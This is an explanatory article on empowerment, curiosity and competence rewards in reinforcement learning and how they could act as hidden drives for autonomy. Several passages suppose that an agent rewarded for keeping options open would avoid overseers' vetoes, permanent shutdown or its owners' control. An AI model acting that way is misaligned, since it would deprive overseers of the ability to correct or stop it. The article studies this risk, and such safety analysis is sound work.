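# Empowerment, curiosity and competence rewards as hidden drives for autonomy in artificial agents

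## Rewards, innate drives and brain-like AGI

Intrinsic rewards are training signals that an artificial agent earns for changes in its own knowledge, skill or influence, whether or not it succeeds at an assigned task. An agent may earn them for encountering something it failed to predict, getting better at achieving a goal it chose itself, or reaching a position from which it could still do many different things. Researchers in robotics and machine learning use these rewards because agents that train only on tasks often explore badly. They took the idea from psychology, where researchers had puzzled over curiosity and play in animals and children.

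An agent rewarded for keeping its options open might learn to avoid control by people who can overrule it or switch it off, because doing so would close some of its options. It might learn this even though nobody wrote escape or independence into its reward. This safety question matters most for brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does not yet exist. Such an AI would have the full range of human abilities and a design based on the brain's, and it would probably need something like curiosity to learn at all.

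### How rewards train an agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the standard set-up. The program is the agent. At each step it is in some state (the current screen of a video game, say), it takes an action, and it receives a new state and a number, the reward. The reward function is the rule that fixes those numbers. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

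$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one when $\gamma = 0.9$, and about nine-tenths as much when $\gamma = 0.99$. The higher value therefore gives the agent far more reason to give up reward now for more reward later.

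This procedure doesn't require the agent to know its reward function. Behavior that earns more reward becomes more frequent, even if the designer never thought of it. Much of the field also assumes that a reward function can capture any goal. In *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025) trace this "reward hypothesis" to the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who equate goals and purposes with maximizing the expected total of a single number.

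A designer usually writes the reward function for a particular task, using a measure such as points in a game or closeness to a target. These extrinsic rewards work well when they are frequent. The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard example of rewards that are too rare. The player moves between rooms collecting keys, torches and other objects, and the agent is rewarded only when it finds an object or reaches a room's exit. With simple exploration methods, the agent usually takes the best action it knows and occasionally takes a random one. Suppose, for illustration, that the first reward is twenty correct moves away and the agent has four possible moves at each step. Random play would find that sequence about once in a trillion attempts. Until then, every policy earns zero, so training has no signal for improving the policy.

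Designers can add stepping-stone rewards by hand, but Aubret and colleagues point out that this takes expert knowledge and often goes wrong in unexpected ways. In a navigation task, a good stepping-stone reward requires knowing the shortest path to the goal, and computing that path already solves the task. An intrinsic reward avoids this problem. An agent rewarded for entering rooms it has rarely seen gets feedback long before it touches a key.

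A motive can be internal without being intrinsic. Oudeyer and Kaplan illustrate the difference with a child's homework in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, a 2008 paper on developmental robotics. A child who works to avoid punishment has an external motive. A child who works to get the job he dreams of has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic because the homework is a means to something else. The motive is intrinsic when the child does the problems for fun.

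Since fun cannot define intrinsic motivation in machines, the two roboticists borrow a criterion from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. A motivation is intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information, such as what the agent expected and what it saw, regardless of what the information is about. By this criterion, seeking surprising situations is intrinsically motivated, but seeking food to keep the body in balance is not. Because the reward does not depend on what the information means, the same reward function can be used in any environment. But it also does not distinguish a harmless surprise from a dangerous one, or a permitted option from a forbidden one, unless a designer adds something that does.

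### Entropy and mutual information

Many intrinsic rewards use two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, as the average amount of information it takes to settle what the outcome was. For an outcome $X$ whose possible values $x$ have probabilities $p(x)$,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

and the base-2 logarithm gives the answer in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. A two-headed coin has none.

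Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

The last term is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains for someone who knows $Y$. Suppose a person tosses a fair coin behind a screen and calls out the result. If the calls are always right, each carries 1 bit of information about the coin. If the caller is wrong one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and each call carries 0.53 bits. If the caller says "heads" or "tails" at random, the calls carry no information. The quantity is symmetric, so the coin carries as much information about the call as the call does about the coin.

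The same arithmetic can measure influence. A robot tosses the coin, presses a switch on heads, leaves it alone on tails, and then looks at a lamp. If the lamp lights exactly when the robot presses the switch, the robot's observation carries 1 bit of information about its action. If someone has cut the lamp's wire, the observation carries 0 bits. Empowerment extends this calculation to everything an agent could do over a set number of steps. It is the most information that the agent's actions could carry into its own future observations or states.

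### Competence and the three needs

The psychology behind these rewards began as a reaction against the idea that all motivation comes from bodily needs. *A History of Human Motivation Theories* (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019) describes Clark Hull's 1943 theory, which derived motivation from four physiological needs: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. Hull held that animals learn whatever reduces the arousal these needs produce. His theory did not easily explain Henry Nissen's earlier observation, in 1930, that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar maze, which raised their arousal and brought them no food. Harry Harlow also found that monkeys kept working at puzzles without any reward, and in 1950 he was the first scientist to use the term "intrinsic motivation".

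Defenders of drive theory tried to explain exploration in several ways. Some proposed that exploring reduces the anxiety that new things cause, but frightened animals explore less, and Harlow's animals seemed excited by novelty. Others proposed that animals explore because exploring has led to food before, but animals explore soon after birth, before they could have learned the link. Others added new drives, one for exploring and another for manipulating objects, until "drive" no longer meant a bodily deficit.

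As an alternative, the Harvard psychologist Robert White argued in 1959 that animals and people have an inborn motive, which he called effectance, to affect their surroundings and develop their capacities. Ryan and colleagues quote him as writing that such activity "satisfies an intrinsic need to deal with the environment".

Lintunen and colleagues note that effectance, the motive White described in his 1959 paper, required the effects of one's actions to be new, whereas recent texts in the same tradition require only that actions have consequences. In a machine, a reward for new effects wanes as the agent becomes familiar with them, but a reward for any effect does not. The latter is much nearer to a control drive, meaning a motive for influence whatever the influence is for. Lintunen and colleagues also separate having an effect from other things called "competence", namely using a skill,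 doing well at a task and growing more capable, and they find a different reward function to match each.

Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, name White as their most direct predecessor. Their self-determination theory holds that people have three inborn psychological needs: competence (being effective), relatedness (caring for others and being cared for by them), and autonomy (acting willingly and in accord with oneself). They distinguish autonomy from independence. By their account, people thrive when these needs are met and deteriorate when they are not, whether or not they consciously value them.

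A psychological need differs from a reward. Deci and Ryan hold that people whose needs are reasonably well met do not necessarily act to satisfy them. Children become competent by playing, for example, but they do not play to feel competent. People often do pursue a need directly when it is unmet, as when someone who feels controlled seeks autonomy. If an engineer turns competence into a reward function, training maximizes it, and the agent never has enough unless the engineer builds in a limit. Evidence that people need competence or autonomy is therefore weak evidence about what an agent would do if it maximized either.

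### Rewards for knowing and rewards for being able

When roboticists took up these ideas, they had a collection of unrelated formulas and no common way to classify them. *What is intrinsic motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2007) supplied a typology whose main division, between knowledge-based and competence-based rewards, is still in use. Knowledge-based rewards compare what the agent predicted, or believed likely, with what it then observed. Competence-based rewards measure how close the agent came to a goal it set itself, or how quickly it is improving. A smaller third class, "morphological" rewards, depends only on patterns among signals that arrive at the same moment, such as synchronized sound and movement, and not on anything the agent has learned.

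An agent with a purely knowledge-based reward could in principle earn it just by watching, while an agent rewarded for reaching goals has to act on the world. Their behavior can differ in this way because being able to predict something doesn't always mean being able to change it, just as an astronomer can forecast an eclipse to the second but can't stop it.

Empowerment is hard to classify as either a knowledge-based or a competence-based reward. Oudeyer and Kaplan list it as knowledge-based because it is calculated from probabilities of observations. But it measures the agent's power to affect those observations, and Lintunen and colleagues use a system with an empowerment reward as a model of competence. A reward labelled "knowledge-based" may therefore also concern what the agent can do.

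### The brain as a learner and a source of rewards

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), which introduces a revised series of posts, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. A model-based learner builds a model of how the world works and uses it to plan.

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. It learns from scratch, so its outputs are useless early in life and become useful with experience. The Steering Subsystem is essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains what evolution built in, including reflexes such as a mouse's flight from a dark shape growing overhead, and it sends rewards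 to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes calls the components of this built-in reward function innate drives. Goals such as getting out of debt form in the Learning Subsystem, from a combination of learned ideas and innate rewards. Getting out of debt is not itself an innate drive, because the Steering Subsystem has no concept of debt.

Byrnes argues that every human motive, compassion as well as hunger, comes directly or indirectly from the Steering Subsystem. One of his arguments is that MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model and plans with it, would keep producing random moves forever if its reward function always returned zero, and would not develop a sense of justice on its own. He also cites neuroscientists' discovery of small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that coordinate parenting, and others that coordinate aggression.

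The claim that the cortex learns from scratch is disputed. Byrnes lists evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby among its likely opponents, along with the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. If they are right that evolution built content into the cortex, that content may partly shape some human motives, and a list of innate rewards would not fully explain the desire for control.

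Programmers of a brain-like AGI would have to decide what to put in its Steering Subsystem, and Byrnes sorts the candidates into three kinds:

- Some the machine needs in order to become intelligent at all. Byrnes's chief example is a curiosity drive, though he thinks developers could probably switch it off later in training. A drive to attend to people and their language may belong here too, since curiosity alone might leave the machine studying the shapes of clouds.
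- Others belong to humans but are optional for intelligence, such as hunger, disgust and the social instincts behind love, guilt and fairness. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can plan and reason well with very different social instincts from most people's.
- The rest are whatever programmers care to invent. They could reward a rising bank balance or a better solar cell. They might also like to reward doing what a human supervisor wants, but nobody knows how to write that one.

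No one has built such a machine, but people are working on parts of it. Byrnes (2026) expects that Randall O'Reilly, Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who all model or theorize about the cortex, would accept most of the learning-from-scratch picture. He also reports that many researchers in "NeuroAI" build brain-region models that start out untrained. Lintunen and colleagues (2025) match the facets of human competence to reward functions already used in artificial agents, and call for experiments on people and machines.

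### When a drive is hidden

Byrnes's examples of the three kinds do not include a drive for autonomy or for control. A programmer could write one in openly, but then it would not be hidden. An AGI could also come to seek freedom from interference as an instrumental goal, a means to something else. For example, the machine with the bank balance might try to escape its owners because they could stop it from making money. Its reward would still be for money, and it would have no motive to escape when escaping did not help it make money.

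A hidden drive for autonomy would be built into the reward itself. The programmers would have written a formula that rewards something harmless-sounding, such as learning or keeping options open, but it would also give higher scores when nobody can restrict the agent, even if the agent has no task that the freedom would help with. Searching the code for the word "autonomy" would not reveal the drive. What would a reward have to measure, and in what environment, for an agent to earn more of it by escaping control?

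## Empowerment as a measure of control over one's own future

Of the intrinsic rewards in use, empowerment comes closest to measuring control itself. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, published by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv in 2005, introduced it as a single score for ranking the situations of any animal or robot that has no particular task. The three researchers had noticed a pattern across very different pursuits, which they summed up as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". Players of the board game Othello try to keep many moves available, a chimpanzee with high status has more choice of mates, and a person with money can engage in more activities. All of them are better placed to do many different things, whether or not they have decided what to do.

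### The definition

Their definition treats the world as a communication channel that runs from the agent's actions back to its own senses. In information theory, a sender puts a signal into a channel and a receiver gets a possibly garbled version out. The capacity of the channel is the most information that the received signal can carry about the sent one, if the sender uses the channel in the best possible way. For Klyubin and colleagues, the signal sent is the agent's next $n$ actions, and the signal received is its sensor reading after the last of them. The agent's empowerment in state $s$ is the capacity of this channel:

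$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s)$$

Here $S_n$ is the observation after $n$ steps, $n$ is the horizon, and $p$ is a rule for how often to pick each sequence of actions. The maximum covers every such rule, including those the agent never follows. Empowerment therefore depends on where the agent is, what it can do and how the world responds, but not on the agent's habits. A robot that always turns left has the same empowerment as an otherwise identical robot in the same spot that moves at random.

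Writing $A$ for the whole sequence of actions, the mutual information splits into two parts:

$$I(A; S_n \mid s) = H(S_n \mid s) - H(S_n \mid A, s)$$

Empowerment depends on the variety of outcomes minus the unpredictability that remains once the agent's action is known. A gambler at a slot machine sees varied outcomes, but pulling the lever with the left or right hand does not affect them. Knowing which hand the gambler used leaves the outcome just as unpredictable, so the choice of hand gives no empowerment.

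When the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach and tell apart. For example, an agent on an open square grid that can step in four directions or stand still can finish on any of 13 cells after two steps. These are its own cell, the four next to it, the four diagonal ones, and the four that lie two steps away in a straight line. Its two-step empowerment is therefore $\log_2 13$, or 3.70 bits. At the dead end of a corridor it can reach only 3 cells, which gives 1.58 bits. Klyubin and colleagues found the same range when they calculated two-step empowerment for every cell of a ten-by-ten maze. If the agent were shut down, or if an overseer vetoed every move, all its commands would have the same result and its empowerment would be 0 bits.

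Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose an agent can light a lamp or leave it dark, but a fault swaps the two effects 10% of the time. The agent's empowerment is then 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit without the fault.

| Situation | Variety (bits) | Unpredictability (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, two steps | 3.70 | 0 | 3.70 |
| End of a corridor, two steps | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
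| Two actions, swapped 10% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Two actions, swapped half the time | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum in the formula matters even on the open grid. Five of the agent's 25 two-step sequences end where they began, while only one leads to the cell two steps due north. If the agent picked all 25 equally often, it would return to its starting cell too often, and its actions would carry only 3.54 bits. To get 3.70 bits, it has to favor the sequences that lead to cells that few sequences reach.

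Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the open grid and measured empowerment over five steps. An agent that could push the box but not see it had 5.93 bits of empowerment everywhere, as if there were no box. When its sensor reported the box's position, its empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because it could tell apart outcomes that differed only in where the box ended up. An agent rewarded for empowerment has no reason to influence anything it cannot observe.

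### Having options and using them

The empowerment formula gives a state a score, but calculating that score doesn't change how a machine behaves. A car has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one, but that doesn't make it seek fuel. An agent learns to seek high-scoring states only if an engineer uses the score as a reward.

The simplest way to use empowerment as a drive is to have the agent always take the action that leads to the highest expected empowerment one step later, as Mohamed and Rezende (2015) did in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They also suggest maximizing total empowerment over the long run, which rewards the agent for every step it remains in a state of high empowerment. A weaker use is to add only the change in empowerment to a task reward. With the right discounting, the gains and losses cancel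 out, and the best policy for the task stays the same. The choice matters for safety because an agent rewarded for its level of empowerment has a lasting reason to protect it.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses a hiker to distinguish being in control from exerting it. Potential empowerment, which is empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it, is the control the hiker could have from a given place. It is highest at the peak, where many trails begin. Effective empowerment is the control that an actual set of behaviors exerts, such as walking down a different trail each time. Training on potential empowerment produces a hiker who climbs to the peak and stays there, because it rewards getting and keeping options and adds nothing for using them. It also doesn't reward exploration as such, so an agent that starts in a good spot may never leave.

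### Plans that react

The original formula, called open-loop empowerment, assumes that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. Real agents observe as they act, which can give them more control. Suppose two buttons open a left door and a right door, a random fault swaps the wiring half the time, and a warning light shows when the wiring is swapped. An agent that chooses its button before seeing the light has no influence over which door opens. An agent that checks the light first can plan to open either door and succeed every time, so its choice of plan carries 1 bit of information about which door opens.

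Reacting makes the information harder to count. A robot that presses a button whenever a light flashes produces presses that carry information about the light, though the robot had no effect on the light. Mutual information cannot tell these two directions of influence apart. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, avoid the problem with directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990:

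$$I(A_{1:n} \to S_{1:n}) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_{1:t};\, S_t \mid S_{1:t-1})$$

At each step, this adds the information that the actions so far carry about the newest observation, beyond what earlier observations revealed. The flash adds nothing because it came before the press. In 2011, Philippe Capdepuy proposed defining empowerment as the largest directed information that any agent that reacts to its observations could achieve, and Abel and colleagues adopt his definition. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, note that empowerment defined this way is never lower than the open-loop value.

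Abel and colleagues also define plasticity, which measures how much an agent's observations can influence its actions. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment over it, and that an agent's own empowerment and plasticity can be in tension. Some designs that give an agent more influence over its environment therefore make its actions less responsive to what it observes.

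### How to compute it

In a small world without noise, a program can try every sequence and count the distinct results. With noise, it has to find the best rule for choosing among sequences, and the standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm of 1972. It starts by giving every sequence the same probability. It then compares the outcomes of each sequence with the average outcomes of all of them, and raises the probability of sequences whose outcomes stand out:

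$$p_{k+1}(a) \propto p_k(a)\, \exp\!\left(\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a, s)\, \ln \frac{p(s' \mid a, s)}{p_k(s' \mid s)}\right)$$

Here $a$ is a whole sequence, $s'$ is an outcome, and $p_k(s' \mid s)$ is the average chance of that outcome in round $k$. The program repeats this step until the estimated capacity stops changing. On the open grid, one round is enough. The agent then reaches all 13 cells equally often, and each of the five sequences that return to the start is a fifth as likely as the sequence that goes two cells north.

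The computation required grows very quickly with the length of the action sequence. An agent with five actions has 25 two-step sequences, 3,125 five-step sequences and more than 30 billion fifteen-step sequences. Images require even more computation because the algorithm also has to sum over possible states, and there are $2^{400}$ possible black-and-white images of 20 by 20 pixels.

Mohamed and Rezende replaced this enumeration with neural networks that learn from experience. Because mutual information is symmetric, a network can estimate empowerment by looking at where the agent started and finished and guessing what it did in between. If $q(a \mid s, s')$ is the probability that the network gives to the sequence the agent really took, then

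$$I(A; S' \mid s) \;\ge\; H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(a \mid s, s')\right]$$

The right-hand side is a lower bound, since no guesser can extract more information than the outcome contains. In the faulty lamp example, a network that assigns 90% probability to its guess after every outcome is correctly calibrated, and the bound equals the true value of 0.53 bits. An overconfident network that assigns 99% gives a bound of 0.32 bits, and one that has learned nothing and assigns 50% gives 0.

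Training goes through these steps:

1. The agent starts in some state, carries out a sequence of actions drawn from an exploration network, and records where it ends up.
2. The guessing network, or decoder, trains on these records to name the sequence from the start and end states.
3. The exploration network shifts toward sequences that the decoder can recognize from their results, with a limit that keeps the optimization from running away.
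4. Another network learns to predict the resulting estimate of empowerment directly from the starting state.
5. The agent uses that estimate as its reward when it chooses real actions, and the new experience feeds the next round.

The method needs no separate model of how the world works. Mohamed and Rezende checked it in rooms with at most 400 states, where they could also compute exact empowerment with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. Both methods found the highest empowerment in the same places, and in a world of two rooms the estimates correlated almost perfectly with the exact values.

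### What empowerment-driven agents did

The classic experiments took place in small simulated worlds. In the maze used by Klyubin and colleagues, cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have the shortest average distance to all other cells. An agent that sought higher empowerment would therefore move toward well-connected places, even though it calculated only ten moves ahead.

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) recounts how Tobias Jung and colleagues applied empowerment to balancing problems in 2011. A simulated pendulum with a motor swung itself up and stayed upright without any reward for being upright. This is probably because a pendulum balanced at the top can fall either way after a small push, so even a weak motor can bring about different futures. The same approach worked for riding a simulated bicycle. But Salge and colleagues found that a pendulum with a stronger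 motor may stay hanging at the bottom, because it can reach everything it needs from there.

Mohamed and Rezende's agents worked from images and looked five steps ahead, with no reward for keys or for safety. In a cross-shaped room, empowerment was highest at the center of the cross. In a world with a locked door, it was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, then near the door. When lava flowed into a maze, the agent built a wall across a corridor and survived behind it. In a physics simulation with a predator, the agent learned to flee.

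*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) describes agents that changed their surroundings as well as their position. In a block world resembling the game *Minecraft*, an agent could move, pick up a block of earth, put it down or destroy it. Three agents had the same controller but different bodies. The one that could climb a single block dug down and built staircases. The one that could fly cleared away the blocks in the middle of its space. The one that could neither climb nor fly usually stood still, because it could not have climbed out of a hole it had dug.

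The researchers then divided the world with a stream of lava. The climbing agent usually took a block from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side. It avoided the lava without a penalty for dying, because a dead agent's commands have no effect and its empowerment is therefore zero. The agent chose one action at a time without planning to build a bridge, and each action toward the bridge happened to increase its options. In another world, where the lava spread over the ground, the same controller produced different solutions on different runs: an island in the lava, a set of tunnels, and a dam with a trench.

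According to the behavioral empowerment hypothesis, evolution has produced organisms that, when they have no specific goal, behave as if they were maximizing empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues argued that natural selection gives too little direct feedback to fit an animal's behavior to every situation, and suggested that organisms might instead have a signal that works across many situations. In the strong version, the organism actually computes its empowerment. Salge and colleagues (2013) propose only the "as if" version for living things, and describe the case for it as inconclusive. Simulations of empowerment-maximizing agents are weak evidence for the hypothesis, because animals may head for open ground or flee from predators for many other reasons. But they show that an artificial agent can appear to preserve itself without a reward written for that purpose.

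Newer versions work in larger and noisier worlds. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents in Crafter, a survival game with 17 actions about gathering materials, making tools and fighting off zombies. Their method uses skills, which are learned behaviors that react to events. If a decoder can identify from the outcome which skill the agent used, the skill counts toward a lower bound on empowerment. One policy steers the agent toward states from which many such skills work, and another carries out the skills. After a billion steps, the agents regularly unlocked 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier intrinsic exploration method.

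The Crafter agents gathered wood and saplings, made tools, dodged or killed enemies and, early in training, built a shelter out of plants and crafting tables. Ji and colleagues also trained agents that were rewarded only for staying alive, and these learned survival skills but not the more complex crafting. Besides keeping the agents alive, empowerment therefore made them accumulate resources, which earlier researchers had predicted but had seen only in simple settings.

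Other recent variants change what empowerment measures. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) introduces a form that works better in noisy and sometimes hostile environments. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) values a key by comparing an agent's empowerment with and without it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) studies groups in which each agent maximizes either its own empowerment or another agent's.

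### Where the measure goes wrong

Empowerment ignores whether the things an agent controls are worth controlling. A robot in front of a mirror scores highly because every gesture can produce a different image. A software agent with an "echo" command, which prints back whatever it receives, scores even higher. Eight letters can spell about 209 billion different strings, so one such command gives the agent 37.6 bits of empowerment, ten times as much as two steps on an open grid. Salge and colleagues (2013) describe the general case, in which an agent can sense all its own past actions. Every action sequence then leaves a different trace, so every state gets the same maximum score.

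The same fault affects agents meant to help someone. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant maximizing a person's empowerment can prefer an interface full of irrelevant controls to one that would let the person reach every goal they might have. Ji and colleagues show that in worlds with continuous quantities, a state can have arbitrarily high empowerment and still give the agent almost no help with a later task. But in worlds with finitely many states, they show that high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to an unknown task, provided that all kinds of task are equally likely.

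Designers choose which variables count toward an agent's empowerment. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues counted only the agent's inventory. If they had counted health, the agent would have gained from being able to lower its own health as well as raise it. They also trained a simulated ant in an arena with a ball. The ant went to the middle of the arena when all 42 variables describing the scene counted, but stayed near the ball when only the ball's position did. An agent's apparently universal drive for control therefore depends largely on what the designer chose for it to control.

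The horizon causes a different problem. With a short horizon, the agent cannot account for anything beyond it. In the block world, the agents did not react to the spreading lava until it began to cut off places they could otherwise have reached. A long horizon takes too much computation and can also make the score useless. With a horizon of 100 steps, an agent in a ten-by-ten maze can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits, and the agent has no reason to move. Salge and colleagues (2013) call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings who can do everything have no reason to prefer one situation to another. Even then, a change the agent could never reverse, such as a permanent shutdown, would lower its score.

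The definition also assumes that the agent has found every relevant action sequence, which no real agent can do. The block-world agents had 12 actions and looked 15 steps ahead, which makes about 15 quadrillion sequences, and they sampled 1,000 of them for each estimate. Salge and colleagues tested how much such sampling misses. In one of their cases, a random sequence leads to a common outcome 91% of the time and to each of nine rare outcomes 1% of the time. By their formula, 100 samples would reveal between six and seven of the ten outcomes on average, giving an estimate of about 2.7 bits instead of the true 3.3.

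Rare action sequences can matter most to an agent's empowerment. If an eight-letter password would unlock a computer network, the true capacity includes everything the agent could do with that network, whether or not it knows the password. An estimate based on random tries or learned skills leaves those options out. The reward used in training therefore reflects the options the agent has discovered, and it can rise when the agent learns a new skill even if the world has not changed. It can also be too low for places the agent has not explored. Salge and colleagues (2014) explain that an agent may mistake its ignorance of such a place for noise and stay away, even though a visit would show that it has more control there than it estimated.

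### Causal entropic forces and maximum occupancy

Alex Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer reached a similar idea from physics in 2013. A causal entropic force pushes a system toward states from which it could follow more varied paths over a fixed time. In their formula, $F = T\,\nabla S_\tau$, the force $F$ points in the direction in which the entropy $S_\tau$ of possible paths over time $\tau$ rises fastest, and $T$ sets its strength. In simulation, the force moved a particle to the middle of a box and balanced a pole on a cart. Mohamed and Rezende report that empowerment produces matching results in simple rooms. But path entropy counts all variety, including variety the agent cannot control, so a screen showing random static would increase it without changing empowerment. Salge and colleagues (2013) write that the link to basic physics depends on a principle of maximum entropy production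 that nobody has derived.

The maximum occupancy principle rewards an agent for the variety of what it actually does, while empowerment measures what it could do. At each step the agent receives $\alpha H(A \mid s) + \beta H(S' \mid s, a)$, the weighted sum of the entropy of its action and the entropy of the resulting state, and it maximizes the discounted total. If $\beta$ is above zero, unpredictable outcomes raise this reward, whereas they lower empowerment. An agent that stood still at a junction would keep its empowerment but receive no reward for varied actions, so the principle keeps it moving. The formula has no term for survival, but the agent still has a reason to avoid death or permanent shutdown, because either would end all variety in its actions and their outcomes.

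## Rewards for curiosity and for competence

An agent can keep earning an empowerment reward as long as its options stay open, even if it has nothing left to learn. A reward for learning should eventually run out, because an agent can't learn what it already knows. However, only some of the commonly used curiosity rewards run out.

Engineers usually add a curiosity reward to a task reward:

$$r_t = r^e_t + \beta\, r^i_t$$

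Here $r^e_t$ is the extrinsic reward, $r^i_t$ is the intrinsic reward, and $\beta$ sets how much curiosity counts. Whether the intrinsic reward fades matters for task performance as well as safety. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) point out in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an intrinsic reward that persists changes the problem the agent is solving, and may leave it with a policy that isn't the best one for the task.

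### Four formulas and two lamps

Suppose one room contains a button and a lamp. The agent knows that the button either always lights the lamp or never does, and it considers the two equally likely. A second room contains a button and a faulty lamp. The agent knows that each press randomly lights this lamp or leaves it dark, with even odds. The first lamp is called the steady lamp and the second the flickering lamp.

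The simplest curiosity reward is based on visit counts. The agent counts how often it has taken action $a$ in state $s$, written $N(s,a)$, and earns $1/N(s,a)$ or, in some older algorithms, $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$. With the first formula, the first press of either button earns 1, the second earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.01. The reward fades whether or not the agent has learned anything. But counting only works if states recur, and a robot's camera rarely records exactly the same image twice. For images, engineers therefore replace the count with a "pseudo-count", an estimate of how familiar an image is.

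Prediction error rewards the agent for being wrong about what happens next. A model $f$ predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the agent earns the squared distance between the prediction and the truth:

$$r^i_t = \lVert f(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

A closely related version uses surprise, $-\log_2 p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, which is higher for outcomes the agent thought less likely. At the steady lamp, the agent gives each outcome a probability of one half before the first press, so either result carries 1 bit of surprise. After that it knows the outcome, so later presses carry none. At the flickering lamp, one half remains the best possible prediction, so every press carries 1 bit.

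Random network distillation doesn't predict the future at all. The engineer sets up a neural network $g$ with random weights and never trains it, so that it turns each observation into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. Another network, $\hat g$, learns to reproduce those numbers, and the agent earns its error:

$$r^i_t = \lVert \hat g(s_{t+1}) - g(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The trained network's error is low on observations like those it was trained on and high on others, so the error measures how unfamiliar an observation is. A lit lamp and a dark lamp are only two observations, and once the network has learned both, the reward is close to zero in both rooms.

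Information gain rewards a change in the agent's beliefs. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about how the world works, the agent earns its uncertainty about $\theta$ before an observation minus its uncertainty afterward:

$$r^i_t = H[p(\theta)] - H[p(\theta \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})]$$

For the steady lamp, $\theta$ is either "always" or "never". The first press reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0, so it yields 1 bit of information gain, and later presses yield none. Pressing the flickering lamp's button yields no information gain, because the result of one random event does not change the agent's beliefs about the lamp.

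| Reward | Steady lamp, press 1 | Steady lamp, press 100 | Flickering lamp, press 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count, $1/N$ | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Prediction error, as surprise | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Random network distillation | high | near 0 | near 0 |
| Information gain | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

A real agent would not know in advance that a lamp was faulty. Suppose it starts with three equally likely hypotheses: the button always works, never works, or works at random. Its uncertainty is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58, bits, and the first press removes 0.67 of them. Once it has seen the lamp both lit and dark after a press, it knows that the lamp is random and has nothing more to learn. Its total information gain from the lamp is therefore at most 1.58 bits, whereas a surprise-seeking agent would get about 1,000 bits from a thousand presses.

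Caron and colleagues prove the general result: information-gain bonuses converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about how its environment behaves and what it rewards. They also explain that engineers often approximate information gain because calculating it exactly requires the agent to keep a probability for every way the world might work, which is impractical for a robot with a camera. One common approximation trains several models on the same experience and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. With the flickering lamp, all the models end up predicting a probability of one half, so the differences disappear.

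### The noisy TV

Researchers call the flickering lamp's effect on curious agents the "noisy TV" problem, after a television showing static. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) distinguish a TV that is already on from one that the agent switches on with a remote control. Both screens are unpredictable and offer nothing to learn, but an agent with a remote can get the reward at any time by producing the noise.

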